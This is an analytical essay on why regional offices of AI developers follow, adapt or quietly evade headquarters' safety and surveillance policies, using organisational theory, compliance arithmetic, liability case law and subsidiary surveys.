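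The Chicago evidence applies only loosely to AI developers. Tyler relied on people's own reports of their conduct, mostly everyday offences such as speeding, and people who respect the law may also be more reluctant to admit breaking it. Employees can leave a company more easily than residents can leave a legal system. Such a survey also measures general tendencies, whereas one engineer with the right access may be enough to set up the ministry's searches.

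Valuing fair procedure could also lead staff to question headquarters' authority. Suppose their country's elected parliament had debated police use of face recognition and approved it with safeguards. Staff might well conclude that parliament had a better claim to decide the question than a committee in California.

### What the office will do

Taken together, these theories give fairly definite predictions for the surveillance ban.

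| Response | Conditions that favour it | What the office would do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adopt | Headquarters can see or block the searches; local courts or public opinion also oppose them; staff think headquarters made the rule fairly | Turn the ministry down and tell headquarters about the request |
| Adapt | The rule fits local cases badly; headquarters and the office need each other; staff expect a fair hearing | Get approval for narrow exceptions, such as missing children |
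| Comply on paper | The office needs both headquarters and the ministry; headquarters cannot easily see the searches | Collect a signed promise and keep no record of use |
| Defy | The office depends on the government more than on headquarters; local law seems to require the sale; staff see the ban as a foreign imposition | Tell headquarters that the sale will go ahead |

If the ministry runs its own copy of the model, the regional office will most likely comply only on paper, because that lets it keep the approval of both headquarters and the ministry. If every search passes through servers that headquarters monitors, the office is much more likely to adopt or adapt the policy. Open defiance should be rare in either case, because it damages the office's standing with headquarters, and a manager who only wants the contract can usually get it with less risk by keeping quiet. Defiance makes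 more sense for a manager who believes headquarters is wrong and wants to say so.

These predictions assume that headquarters wants the office to follow the ban. *Symbolic pressures and the subtle dynamics of the institutional game* disputes that assumption for policymakers in general, arguing that they often promote practices while silently expecting organisations to adopt them only for show, and that this works only when both sides share the background understanding. A country manager might notice that headquarters announced the ban loudly, set her the same sales target as before and never asked about the ministry. She could reasonably conclude that she should not take the ban too seriously. But she could be wrong, and thousands of miles from headquarters she has few chances to find out through casual conversation. If she is right, headquarters shares responsibility for what she does.

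### Where the theories are weak

The most serious problem is that these theories can explain almost any outcome after the fact, because a researcher who already knows the outcome can always find an audience whose approval would account for it. If the office refuses the ministry, the researcher can say it wanted legitimacy at headquarters. If it makes the sale openly, the researcher can say it wanted legitimacy in the host country, and if it complies on paper, that it wanted both.

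The theories can be tested only if the researcher predicts an office's response before learning what it was. She would first need to record how much of the office's revenue comes from the government, what headquarters can see, and whether headquarters consulted the staff. A good test would compare two offices with similar governments and the same ban, only one of which runs the model on headquarters' servers. If both complied on paper to the same extent, that would be evidence against the prediction about visibility.

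Even the links between the theory's main ideas are uncertain. Boxenbaum and Jonsson, in *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling*, reviewed four decades of research on how organisations come to resemble one another, how practices spread and how organisations decouple those practices from their work. They listed the causal relationships among these processes as one of the things the field had not examined. The large AI developers have all published rather similar safety frameworks, but this does not establish that some of them adopted theirs for show, because the similarity could equally come from similar laws or from engineers who worry about the same dangers.

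The theories also explain little about who gains from a breach. Meyer and Rowan explained how looking proper helps an organisation gain resources and survive, but the people in an office have different interests. The sales director may earn a bonus from the ministry's contract, while the lawyer who drafted the form earns none and risks blame if the searches become public. Finance staff at headquarters also count the revenue and may be reluctant to ask where it came from. Two offices with the same government, parent and ban could behave quite differently because only one pays commission on public contracts, a difference that a researcher who studied only their legitimacy would have no reason to look for.

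## What theories of internal control predict

A sales director who earns commission on the ministry's contract creates what economists call an agency problem, because she acts for the company but has different interests from its owners and better information than they do. The same is true of the country manager above her. Headquarters wants revenue without a scandal, while the country manager wants to meet her sales target and knows much more than anyone in California about what the ministry plans to do with its street cameras. Internal control means the procedures, checks and reporting lines a company uses to make sure its staff follow its rules. Theorists of internal control start from what the manager stands to gain or lose and ask what headquarters could change.

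### When it pays to comply

A manager who thinks only about consequences compares the cost of following a policy with what a breach is likely to cost her. Her unit complies when

**C ≤ s·p·L + d·S**

- C is the local cost of complying, which covers everything the office gives up by following the policy, such as the ministry's contract, the commission on it and the weeks that staff spend on a review.
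- p is the added chance of harm, or how much likelier a harmful event becomes if the office breaks the rule.
- L is the company's loss if the harm happens, including fines and lost customers.
- s is the unit's share of that loss, from 0 to 1.
- d is the chance that headquarters detects the breach.
- S is the sanction, such as a lost bonus or a lost job.

The office itself bears s·p·L of the expected damage and can expect punishment of d·S. If the sum of these is less than C, the office does better by breaking the rule.

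Suppose that losing the contract costs the company as much as it costs the office. The company as a whole is then better off complying whenever C is at most p·L. An office that bore the entire loss (s = 1) would make the same decision as headquarters even without supervision. A country office usually bears only a small part, because headquarters pays the fine and offices in other countries also lose customers. Some breaches therefore benefit the office but damage the company. Headquarters can prevent all of these breaches by making d·S at least (1 − s)·p·L, the expected loss to the rest of the company.

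The formula suggests that a severe sanction can make up for rare inspections, but a company can do little more than dismiss a manager and perhaps take back her bonus. Once S reaches this ceiling, headquarters has to raise d or s, or lower C.

The condition treats an office as one risk-neutral person who knows all six quantities, but real managers have to guess them. If the country manager believes that nobody at headquarters reads usage logs, she treats d as close to zero even if somebody reads them every week. L also leaves out harm that costs the company nothing. If the police arrest the protesters and no newspaper traces the arrests to the model, L may be close to zero.

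### Who decides in practice

Headquarters often has the formal power to approve or reject a regional office's contract. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) explains why the office may still have considerable influence over the decision. It distinguishes formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision. A superior with formal authority can always overrule a subordinate, but she will often choose not to if he knows much more than she does and their aims are not too far apart.

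"Formal and Real Authority in Organizations" (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models a superior and a subordinate who must choose one of several projects that look identical at first. Each can spend effort to find out what the projects would bring. The superior succeeds with probability E and the subordinate with probability e. If she succeeds, she picks the project she likes best. If she fails and he succeeds, she accepts his proposal, because it will probably be worth something to her and she might choose worse without it. He therefore makes the decision with probability (1 − E)·e, although he never has the right to make it.

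The superior might be a contract reviewer at headquarters with forty files to read, one of which describes a "public safety analytics" project in a country she has never visited. The country manager has met the minister and knows what the project's searches are for. Unless the reviewer investigates, her approval adds very little to the manager's decision.

Aghion and Tirole identified several conditions that shift real authority towards the subordinate. One is overload, because a superior with many subordinates has less time to learn about each. In their model, a firm gains by giving superiors somewhat more people than they can comfortably supervise, because the subordinates then show more initiative. That may be sensible in sales, but it is a poor way to staff a safety review. Urgency has a similar effect. Investigating delays the project, so a superior makes only a cursory check when the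 project will soon lose its value. An office that promises a ministry a product for the start of the school year creates this urgency. They also suggested, without working it out formally, that subordinates might submit projects their superior would dislike late, to reduce the chance of being overruled. A reviewer could reasonably treat a late request as a reason to look harder.

Having several superiors can also help the subordinate. If they all benefit when any one of them checks him, each may leave the checking to the others, and he may be able to play them off against one another. A country manager who answers to a regional sales chief, a legal department and a safety committee could be in this position.

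The model assumes that the subordinate's favourite project is at least somewhat good for the superior, but a surveillance contract could be much worse than no contract. Aghion and Tirole considered such a case in a footnote and found that the superior's formal authority regains some force if the subordinate can supply information that she can verify. She can refuse to approve anything until he gives her evidence that rules out the harmful project. For the ministry's contract, that evidence might be the technical specification or access to usage logs. The official's signed promise would not be enough, because nobody at headquarters can verify it.

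Keeping decisions at headquarters can, however, leave headquarters less informed. In the model, a subordinate whose aims differ widely from his superior's keeps useful information to himself, because a better-informed superior is more likely to overrule him. A country manager who expects a refusal therefore has reason to say little about the ministry. But letting her decide would be worse, because a scandal would also damage other offices. Aghion and Tirole expected companies to centralise decisions that affect other offices, such as advertising and bargaining with unions.

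### Control by results, rules and shared values

In *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms* (1979), the management scholar William Ouchi examined how organisations get people with different aims to cooperate. His first example was a company that distributed parts. Its purchasing department had 22 employees, who bought about 100,000 different items a year from some 3,000 manufacturers. Its warehouses needed about 1,400 people, roughly 150 of them managers. The purchasing staff could use competing bids to judge whether a price was fair, but the warehouse foremen had to watch people work and compare what they saw with written rules.

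Ouchi called these two methods market and bureaucratic control. He called the third clan control, in which an organisation selects and trains people to share its aims so that they need little watching. Which one works depends on whether managers can measure results and whether they know which actions produce them. A manager in a tin-can factory can watch the process, and the owner of a fashion boutique can count sales. In the Apollo programme both were possible, and the engineers monitored every step because even one failure would have been unacceptable. In a corporate research laboratory neither is possible, since the value of a discovery may not be clear for decades, so the laboratory relies on recruitment, professional training and ritual.

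Each method changes a different part of the compliance condition. Commission on sales, the usual form of control by results, increases C, because an office that refuses the ministry loses the commission too. Paying for safe results would instead raise s, but a year without a scandal may be due to luck rather than care. Rules work through d and S, provided that somebody checks that staff follow them. Shared values lower the C that staff feel, since people who think the searches are wrong do not regret losing the contract. Staff who feel no loss comply even when headquarters would never detect a breach and the harm would cost the company nothing.

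*Markets, Bureaucracies, and Clans* (Ouchi, 1980) describes when each method of control is efficient. Market control suits cases where aims differ sharply but performance is easy to judge, clan control suits cases where aims are shared but performance is hard to judge, and bureaucracy suits cases where both problems are moderate. None of the three works well for enforcing a surveillance ban in a country whose government runs its own copy of the model, because the regional office wants the sale and headquarters cannot see the government's searches. Headquarters would do better to run the model on its own servers, which makes conduct easier to judge, or to end commission on government contracts, which brings the two sides' aims closer.

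The work of an overseas laboratory calls for different kinds of control. A developer can control access to model weights much as the Apollo engineers controlled a flight, by logging every step. The search for dangerous capabilities that nobody has thought of yet is closer to the work of Ouchi's research laboratory, and depends on whether the researchers want to find them. Shared values take time to develop, however, and Ouchi thought that clan control copes badly with high turnover and a varied workforce. A developer that opens several foreign offices in a year and hires their heads from other companies can hardly rely on clan control at first.

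### The parts of a control system

Companies have turned these ideas into checklists. The best known comes from the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), a joint project of five American accounting, finance and auditing associations. COSO's *Internal Control* (2013) defines internal control as a process, carried out by a company's board, managers and other staff, that gives reasonable assurance about its operations, reporting and compliance with the law. The framework has five components, with seventeen principles under them, and a company can apply it to a single subsidiary.

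| COSO component | What it could mean in a country office | Effect on the condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Control environment | Promotion depends on conduct as well as revenue | Lowers C, raises S |
| Risk assessment | Staff work out which customers could misuse the model | Improves the office's estimates of p and L |
| Control activities | Someone outside the sales team approves government contracts | Raises d, or makes the breach impossible |
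| Information and communication | Staff know the current rule and can easily ask about it | Lowers C, raises d |
| Monitoring activities | Reviewers test the other components and report what they find | Raises d |

COSO distinguishes a component that is present, meaning that it exists in the system's design, from one that is functioning, meaning that people use it. An approval form that staff sign without reading is present but not functioning, which is a case of decoupling. Under the framework, a company with a major deficiency in any component cannot claim to have effective internal control.

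The framework also lists limits that no design removes. Managers can override controls, and people who are supposed to check one another can collude. Separating duties is a standard protection against a single dishonest employee, but it requires enough people. In a forty-person office, the person who approves a contract may well be friends with the person who sold it.

### Three lines

The three lines model assigns these tasks to three groups of people. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body, published a version in 2013 and revised it in 2020 and 2026. *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) reports that the latest revision kept the basic structure. The first line consists of those who make and sell products, and they manage the risks of their own work. The second consists of specialists in risk, law and compliance,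 who advise and challenge the first. The third consists of internal auditors, who examine the work of both and are independent of management because they report to the board.

Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, assigned these roles within an AI company. Research leads and product managers would be responsible for the risks of their own projects, with a senior executive responsible overall. Legal, compliance and risk teams would support and question them. Large technology companies already had internal auditors, who could add AI specialists, while smaller laboratories would have to appoint at least one auditor. Microsoft adopted a version of the model after a sanctions case. In a regional unit, the country manager and sales staff would manage the risk of a government contract, a compliance officer would question how they did so, and auditors from headquarters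 would visit occasionally. Making the manager answerable for harm raises s, and the compliance officer and auditors raise d.

The model is very popular but almost untested. Schuett cited a 2015 survey of internal audit professionals in 166 countries in which 75 per cent of those familiar with the model said their organisation followed it. He found no good study of whether the model reduces risk. There is some evidence for internal audit alone. A survey of 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany compared audited and unaudited units of the same company, and found that managers of the audited units perceived a greater fall in risk. The sample is small, and managers who have just passed an audit may feel safer even if the risk has not changed.

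In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), Schuett added that audits slow work down, that senior managers can capture the auditors, and that the benefits depend on whether individual auditors can recognise a bad practice. How far AI developers use auditors in this way is uncertain. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) found little evidence that independent checks covered compliance with the developers' own safety frameworks. Most outside checks concerned particular model capabilities or information security. Microsoft's 2026 framework gives internal audit a role, but how often its auditors examine foreign offices is not public.

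Gomez and colleagues described audits at several levels. A systems audit would test whether access controls and logs work in daily use, which matters most for an overseas laboratory. A governance audit would cover release decisions, escalation and overrides, which matters more for a country office. They expected governance audits to cost less and delay releases less than audits of the models themselves. They also recommended planning audits according to risk instead of visiting business units in rotation. This uses auditors efficiently, but a small sales office that headquarters regards as low-risk may never be audited. Its manager would be right to think that d is low, and headquarters may have misjudged the risk because she told it so little.

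### A compliance officer who answers to the country manager

A developer might try to solve this problem by placing a compliance officer in every country office. If she reports to the country manager, she is a weak check. Headquarters learns of a breach through her only if she notices it and then reports it. Her contribution to d is therefore the product of those two probabilities, and reporting to the country manager lowers both.

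The compliance officer may not notice the breach because she sees only what the sales team shows her. Schuett recounted this criticism of the second line in general, along with the objections that its staff often lack the expertise to challenge the people they oversee and are too close to those who make the profits. The country manager decides which meetings the compliance officer attends and what files she receives. If she does notice a breach, she has to weigh reporting it against keeping quiet. She may lose a pay rise or her job if she reports it, since the country manager decides both. She risks little by keeping quiet unless headquarters later finds out that she knew.

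A compliance officer's presence could even reduce the overall chance of detecting policy breaches. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior checks less when she thinks that someone else has done the work and shares her aims. Staff at headquarters who see a compliance officer's name on a contract may read it less carefully than they would have without it.

A local reporting line has advantages, though. An officer who belongs to the office hears about the ministry's plans informally, long before anyone writes them down, and colleagues may say nothing to someone they regard as headquarters' informer. A reasonable compromise would keep her in the office, with the country manager directing her daily work, while headquarters set her pay, approved any dismissal and received her reports directly. She would still be part of management. A small developer might also be tempted to save money by putting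 its head of audit in charge of compliance, but he would then be checking his own work. According to IIA Belgium's *Statement of Position* page, the 2026 revision requires safeguards for the auditors' independence in such cases.

### Where the predictions differ

Control theory and legitimacy theory share many predictions, including that an office will follow the surveillance ban more closely if headquarters can see the searches. To tell the theories apart, a researcher needs to study changes that affect pay and detection but not whether staff see the rule as legitimate, or the reverse.

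She also has to decide in advance what counts as a cost. If C can include embarrassment, pride and the minister's friendship, control theory can explain any outcome after the fact, as legitimacy theory can. The predictions below are therefore based only on costs in money, careers, staff time and sanctions.

Control theorists disagree about the effect of adding audits. In the standard monitoring model, both sides know in advance which actions are wrong, such as embezzlement, and more checking always improves behaviour. Aghion and Tirole pointed out that the effect can reverse when the subordinate's job is to find things out, because a superior who investigates everything leaves the subordinate less reason to try. By that reasoning, audits should reduce sales that break a clear ban, but they might also make researchers abroad less inclined to look for dangers that headquarters has not listed.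 Ouchi, whose view here is close to the sociologists', warned that explicit monitoring offends people's sense of autonomy and tends to produce grudging compliance, which then requires still closer supervision.

| Change at headquarters | Control theory | Legitimacy theory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adds audits of country offices | Fewer breaches, mainly of clear rules that auditors can check | Better paperwork, and more breaches out of sight if staff take the audits as a sign of distrust |
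| Ends commission on government contracts | Fewer breaches, because refusing a customer costs less | Little change while the office still needs the ministry's approval |
| Consults country staff before writing a rule, with the same pay and checks | No change | Closer compliance, especially where nobody is checking |
| Excuses a large customer at home from the rule, with the same checks abroad | No change, unless managers abroad conclude that sanctions will be lighter for them too | Weaker compliance abroad, because staff think the rule unfair |
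| Has compliance officers report to headquarters instead of the country manager | More breaches come to light | Colleagues may confide in the officers less, so fewer may come to light |

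## How incentives change when the policy is a safety standard

The compliance condition applies to any rule headquarters sets, from sales targets to accounting standards. With safety standards, the quantities in the condition differ from those for other rules in their size and in how hard they are to find out.

An office that skips a safety review will usually suffer no consequence, because the accident that the review guards against is rare. By contrast, an office has to explain a missed sales target at the end of the quarter, an auditor can find a false entry in the accounts, and customers send back faulty goods. If each skipped review added a 0.1 per cent chance of a serious accident, a manager who skipped a hundred reviews would still have about a 90 per cent chance of causing no accident. If none happened, her experience would wrongly suggest that reviews are a waste of time.

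The benefits of a successful review are almost as hard to see. If reviewers find that a tutoring assistant gives distressed pupils bad advice and engineers correct it, nobody can name the pupils who would have come to harm. But the weeks of delay reduce revenue from that country, so a manager who waits has to explain the lost revenue without a visible benefit to justify it. Most of the loss from an accident would also fall outside the regional office, as it would in a scandal over the surveillance contract.

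### Working out the price of a skipped review

Suppose, for illustration, that waiting for a review costs a country office $0.5 million, and that skipping it adds a 0.1 per cent chance of an accident that would cost the company $1 billion. The office would bear 2 per cent of that loss.

The company's expected loss from skipping the review is 0.001 × $1 billion, or $1 million. That is twice what the review costs, so the company should want the review done. The office's share of the expected loss is only $20,000, so it has an expected gain of $480,000 from launching without the review.

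To remove this gain, headquarters has to make the expected sanction, d·S, at least $480,000. If it detects 10 per cent of breaches, the sanction has to be $4.8 million, which is far more than most companies could take from a country manager. If it detects 60 per cent, $800,000 is enough. The table shows what each change would have to achieve on its own.

| What headquarters changes | Value at which the office waits for the review |
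| --- | --- |
| Sanction, with detection at 10 per cent | $4.8 million |
| Sanction, with detection at 60 per cent | $0.8 million |
| Detection, with a sanction of $1 million | 48 per cent |
| The office's share of the loss, with no sanction | 50 per cent, up from 2 per cent |
| Cost of delay, with detection at 10 per cent and a sanction of $1 million | $120,000, down from $500,000 |

The cost of delay may be the easiest of these for a developer to change. If the review takes ten weeks and each week costs the office $50,000, shortening the review to just over two weeks would be enough. Hiring more reviewers could therefore prevent more breaches than hiring more investigators.

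Teaching managers about the danger would have a limited effect. With no threat of punishment, the office would wait for the review only if skipping it added at least a 2.5 per cent chance of the accident, whereas the company wants the review whenever skipping it adds more than 0.05 per cent. Even if a training course persuaded the manager that the risk was ten times higher than she had thought, her office's share of the expected loss would be only $200,000, too little to make the office wait. The course might still work if she cares about the people an accident would hurt.

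Headquarters faces a similar problem in relation to the public. Suppose the accident would also do $4 billion of damage to people the company would never compensate. The total expected harm from skipping the review would be $5 million, but a company that counted only its own losses would drop any review that cost more than $1 million.

### Safety work that nobody can measure

The calculation treats a review as a step that an office either takes or skips. But much safety work depends on how much effort staff put in, such as whether they ask one more question about a customer's plans. Staff can complete every required step with very little effort.

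In Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), an employee divides her attention among several tasks, some of which her employer can measure much better than others. If the employer pays a large bonus for an easily measured task, she spends less time on the rest. An employer that values all the tasks may therefore do best to pay a fixed wage, even if it can measure one kind of output accurately and its staff respond strongly to bonuses.

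A sales director with a free hour could call a potential customer or reread the interior ministry's technical specification. The call might earn her a commission, while rereading the specification will never affect her pay. A sanction for skipping reviews doesn't change her choice, because she has already submitted the review form. If she earned a fixed salary, she would at least lose nothing by rereading the specification.

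Holmstrom and Milgrom also considered how to divide tasks between jobs. A company can pay one person by results to do the measurable work and another a fixed salary to do the work that is hard to measure. In a country office, one person would sell and another would assess customers, but the assessor, like a local compliance officer, would depend on the sales team for information.

Headquarters can create the same problem by measuring safety badly. If it counts training courses and completed forms, it will probably get more of both, but staff may make time for them by shortening the conversations where they learn what a customer intends. This argument depends on the tasks competing for attention. A salesperson who studies a customer's plans may both sell more and notice more misuse, and commission would then do less damage.

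### When one careless office can ruin the others

An office's best decision can also depend on what it expects other offices to do. In *Interdependent Security*, Kunreuther and Heal (2002) modelled this problem with airlines deciding whether to screen baggage. An airline that screens its own bags can still lose a plane to a bomb in a bag transferred from another airline. They cited the 1988 Lockerbie bombing, in which the bag containing the bomb started in Malta and changed planes twice.

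The simplest version has two identical airlines. Screening costs an airline c and removes the chance, p, that a bomb from its own check-in desks destroys one of its planes. If the other airline does not screen, the chance that a bomb arrives from it is q. A disaster costs L, and a second bomb adds nothing to the loss.

If the other airline screens, an airline saves pL by screening, so it screens whenever c is less than pL. If the other airline does not screen, an airline that screens expects to lose c + qL, and one that does not expects to lose pL + (1 − p)qL. Screening is then the cheaper choice only if

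**c < pL(1 − q)**

This threshold is lower because an airline's own screening achieves nothing if a bomb from the other airline destroys the plane anyway.

In Kunreuther and Heal's example, p is 0.2, q is 0.1, L is 1,000 and c is 185, so the two thresholds are 180 and 200. An airline would screen whatever the other did if screening cost less than 180, and would never screen if it cost more than 200. At 185, there are two stable outcomes. If both airlines screen, each pays 185, and one that stopped would expect to lose 200. If neither screens, each expects to lose 280. Both would be better off if both screened, but an airline that started alone would expect to lose 285.

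Kunreuther and Heal applied the same reasoning to divisions of one firm. They cited Barings, a British bank destroyed by a single trader in its Singapore branch, and Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that went bankrupt largely because of its Houston branch. Staff in a careful branch could not have saved either firm, and they would have had less reason to pay for their own precautions if they had expected the collapse.

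The number of offices matters too, especially where one failure can hurt all of them. Kunreuther and Heal give the example of a computer network, where one infected machine can infect every other. For n machines, the lower threshold becomes pL(1 − q)^(n − 1). With the figures above, it is 180 for two machines, about 77 for ten and 27 for twenty. The theft of an AI model's weights, or a scandal that closes the company, is more like the infected network than the bomb, which can destroy only one plane.

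These probabilities are far higher than most AI developers would expect. If each of nineteen other offices had a 0.5 per cent chance of ruining the company in a given year, the lower threshold would be only about 9 per cent below the upper one, so few offices would have costs between the two. In the worked example, the more serious problem is still that the office bears only 2 per cent of the loss. Interdependence matters much more if staff believe, rightly or wrongly, that their colleagues abroad are reckless.

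A small change may be enough to move an office that is stuck in the worse outcome. In the two-airline example, a fine of slightly more than 5 makes screening worthwhile whatever the other airline does. Convincing each office that the others comply might even be enough, so headquarters has a reason to show every office which ones have completed their reviews. In *Modeling interdependent risks*, Heal and Kunreuther (2007) worked out the smallest group whose investment would lead everyone else to invest, and found that it was also the cheapest group to win over. At an AI developer, this might mean persuading a few large offices first.

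Telling staff how careful everyone else is can backfire. People gain little from a vaccination if everyone around them already has one, and Kunreuther and Heal showed that some would then choose to go without. Offices that all test the same model for the same flaw can likewise each leave the work to the others. Headquarters would do better to give each office a different test.

### A reputation that every office shares

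Subsidiaries can also damage one another without an accident on the scale of Barings. *Orchestrating Corporate Social Responsibility in the Multinational Enterprise* (Geisler Asmussen and Fosfuri, 2019) presents a mathematical model of a company whose headquarters invests in a worldwide reputation for responsible conduct, which raises every subsidiary's profits. Each subsidiary can earn more by behaving irresponsibly in ways that are legal and hard for headquarters to observe. If outsiders find out, the offender loses the benefit of the reputation and the other subsidiaries lose some or all of it.

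For a company with a single office, the reputation works like the sanction in the compliance condition. If skipping the review gains the office $480,000 and outsiders detect one breach in ten, the reputation must be worth at least $4.8 million to the office for it to comply. With more offices, each has to allow for the chance that another will ruin the reputation first. Geisler Asmussen and Fosfuri assumed, in effect, that each manager thinks every other office has a 50% chance of misbehaving. If one scandal destroys the reputation everywhere, their formula requires it to be worth about $12.7 million to each of twenty offices for all of them to comply.

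Headquarters can respond by spending more on its reputation, so that each office has more to lose. Heavy spending on publicity about responsibility could therefore be a sign of good conduct abroad, whereas theorists of decoupling would suspect it of covering for bad conduct. The method becomes too expensive as the company grows. In one illustration, companies with up to five subsidiaries needed no special measures, those with six to eleven spent more on reputation, those with twelve to twenty used direct control, and larger ones accepted irresponsible subsidiaries. The two authors chose the figures that determine these cut-offs and did not test the model on real companies.

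Outside scrutiny can make a company more profitable when it wants its subsidiaries to behave well. If journalists and campaigners are likely to expose misconduct at a subsidiary, its managers have more reason to comply, and headquarters can spend less on controlling them. An AI developer might therefore gain by letting local researchers test the version of its chatbot sold in their country. A company that has decided to tolerate misconduct gains from secrecy instead, so customers may learn something about a company's intentions from its willingness to admit outsiders.

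In the model, headquarters can also hire country managers who value responsible conduct for its own sake. A smaller threat to their profits is enough to motivate these managers, but Geisler Asmussen and Fosfuri assumed that they might also spend the subsidiary's money on good causes that don't improve the company's reputation.

### Why a parent might prefer not to supervise

Almost all these remedies require headquarters to take a closer interest in its subsidiaries. Under English law, this can make the parent company liable for harm its subsidiaries cause.

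In the UK Supreme Court case *Vedanta Resources PLC and another v Lungowe and others* (2019), about 1,826 Zambian citizens brought a claim in England over alleged toxic emissions from a copper mine, against the mine's Zambian operator and its parent, Vedanta Resources. Vedanta argued that a parent could never owe a duty of care to outsiders merely because it issued group-wide policies and expected its subsidiaries to follow them. Lord Briggs rejected that argument, according to Corporate Law and Governance (2019), a legal blog. He added that even where the policies alone do not create a duty, the parent may acquire one if it actively implements them through training, supervision and enforcement.

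In *Okpabi and others v Royal Dutch Shell Plc and another* (2021), some 42,500 people in the Niger Delta blamed Shell for leaks from pipelines that its Nigerian subsidiary operated. The UK Supreme Court asked how far the parent had taken over management of the relevant activity or shared it with the subsidiary, as Corporate Law and Governance (2021) reported. Control could be evidence of this but was not the test. *Supreme Court Okpabi v Royal Dutch Shell*, by the claimants' solicitors Leigh Day, lists other ways a parent might acquire a duty of care, such as issuing defective policies for the group.

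A parent that thinks only of its own losses could conclude that it should supervise less. Suppose that an unsupervised subsidiary has a 0.15 per cent chance of an accident that would cost the parent $1 billion, an expected loss of $1.5 million. Supervision cuts the chance by two-thirds, to 0.05 per cent, but it also means that the parent would have to pay the victims $2 billion if an accident happened. The parent's expected loss is still $1.5 million, and it must also pay for the supervision.

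However, a parent company may also be responsible if it publicly claims to supervise its subsidiaries and does not. The Supreme Court relied partly on Vedanta's own published statements, according to *Parent Companies can have a Duty of Care* (2019). AI developers also publish statements about their oversight, so a developer that kept its published framework but stopped checking its overseas laboratories could have the liability without the protection that checks provide. It would be safer to check properly or to promise less, and some lawyers may well recommend promising less.

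The strength of this discouragement in practice is uncertain. The Supreme Court decided only that the claims could proceed. In the Shell case it found a real issue to be tried, as UKSC Blog's *Case Comment* explains. The Zambian claims ended in a settlement covering more than 2,500 villagers, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Vedanta Resources PLC and another v Lungowe and others*. *Lungowe v Vedanta*, an analysis by the law firm Freshfields, expected claimants to use group policies mainly to get past the early stages of a case. Even getting that far can burden a parent, which may have to disclose internal documents.

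Both cases also concerned the effects of pollution on people and land. English courts are much more willing to award damages for injury and damaged property than for purely financial loss, so victims of an AI-assisted fraud would find it harder to sue. Many large developers have American parent companies, and an English judgment does not bind American courts.

### When departing from the rule is safer

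The calculations above assume that compliance is safer than a breach. *Working to Rule, or Working Safely?* (2013), a review by Andrew Hale and David Borys of the evidence on workplace safety rules, describes two views of such rules. On one view, experts write the rules, workers follow them and managers try to eliminate violations. On the other, no written rule can cover every situation, and much of a skilled worker's competence is adapting rules to circumstances. Some departures therefore make work safer, because the people on the spot know the hazard. Hale and Borys drew on both views in proposing that companies monitor how staff use the rules, involve staff in writing them and keep revising them.

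The argument fits some AI policies well. Suppose headquarters requires every version of its chatbot to give distressed users the number of a national helpline. In one country the helpline closes at six in the evening, so local staff replace it with a hospital's night line. Headquarters should want them to make this change, because they know something headquarters does not, they will soon hear if the hospital fails to answer, and any mistake affects people in their own country.

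Local experience is a poor guide to whether rules protecting model weights are needed. An engineer in an overseas laboratory might find a rule requiring two people to approve access slow and unnecessary, and copy the weights to her own server for a weekend experiment. If the weights were stolen, the thief could run the model in any country, and headquarters could not get it back. The engineer may understand the system better than anybody at headquarters, but she has probably never experienced a theft of weights, and she would learn very little about the risk from twenty weekends without one. Local experience is an equally poor guide to the need for tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons or attacks on computer networks.

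Some cases fall in between, such as when an election campaign uses a chatbot to spread false stories in a language spoken on both sides of a border. Staff in one country may be the first to understand the stories, but voters in the other may suffer most. The staff's knowledge is a good reason for headquarters to consult them quickly, but it doesn't give them the right to decide for the neighbouring country.

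It also matters whether an office departs from the policy by being stricter or looser. An office that withdraws a feature it thinks is dangerous gives up its own revenue and usually puts nobody else at greater risk, so headquarters could let it act at once and explain afterwards. An office that wants to apply a rule more loosely should get agreement first if a mistake could harm people elsewhere.

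Heavy sanctions make it harder for headquarters to learn from useful departures from policy. If the $4.8 million penalty applied to every change, the staff who replaced the helpline would have good reason to hide what they did. Their change would then be a bypass, and offices with the same problem would never hear of the solution. Headquarters could exempt departures that staff report promptly, but only where any mistake would be local and reversible. Without those limits, a manager could launch before the review and avoid the penalty by reporting it the next morning.

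## Surveys and field studies of multinational subsidiaries

Researchers have tested parts of both theories on real offices. The most useful studies compare units of a single multinational company. The units all receive the same policy from the same headquarters, so the differences between them must come mostly from elsewhere, such as the host country, the local managers or the unit's relationship with its parent. These studies concern quality management, social responsibility and workplace safety. Nobody appears to have published a comparable survey of an AI developer's offices.

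### Carrying out a practice without believing in it

Kostova and Roth (2002), in *Adoption of an organizational practice by subsidiaries of multinational corporations*, tested a theory that Kostova had published in 1999. They surveyed 534 managers and 3,238 other employees at 104 locations of one multinational in ten countries. They studied the adoption of quality management, a set of methods for preventing defects that the parent wanted its units to use.

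They measured internalisation separately from implementation, which is how far a unit follows the formal rules of the practice. A unit can score high or low on each, which gives four patterns of adoption. The last column of the table shows each pattern for a rule that products must pass a safety review before release.

| Pattern | Implementation | Internalisation | What an office might do about safety reviews |
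| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Active | High | High | Submits every product and tells the reviewers about worries they did not ask about |
| Ceremonial | High | Low | Submits every form on time and writes as little as possible |
| Assent | Low | High | Thinks reviews are a good idea but rarely has the staff to prepare for them |
| Minimal | Low | Low | Launches products and gives little thought to reviews |

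If headquarters only counts forms, it cannot tell active offices from ceremonial ones. The assent pattern is also easy to misread. An office that skips reviews may look defiant when it needs more engineers, and a sanction would do little to help.

Kostova and Roth explained the differences between units by two sets of influences. One is the host country's institutional profile, meaning its laws, shared knowledge and values as they bear on the practice. The other is the unit's relationship with its parent, meaning how much it depends on, trusts and identifies with the parent. They found general support for this model and specified the conditions that lead to ceremonial adoption. *Unpacking the Institutional Complexity in Adoption of CSR Practices in Multinational Enterprises* summarises their outcomes as a range from full adoption with internalisation, through adoption of the formal aspects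 only, to little or no adoption.

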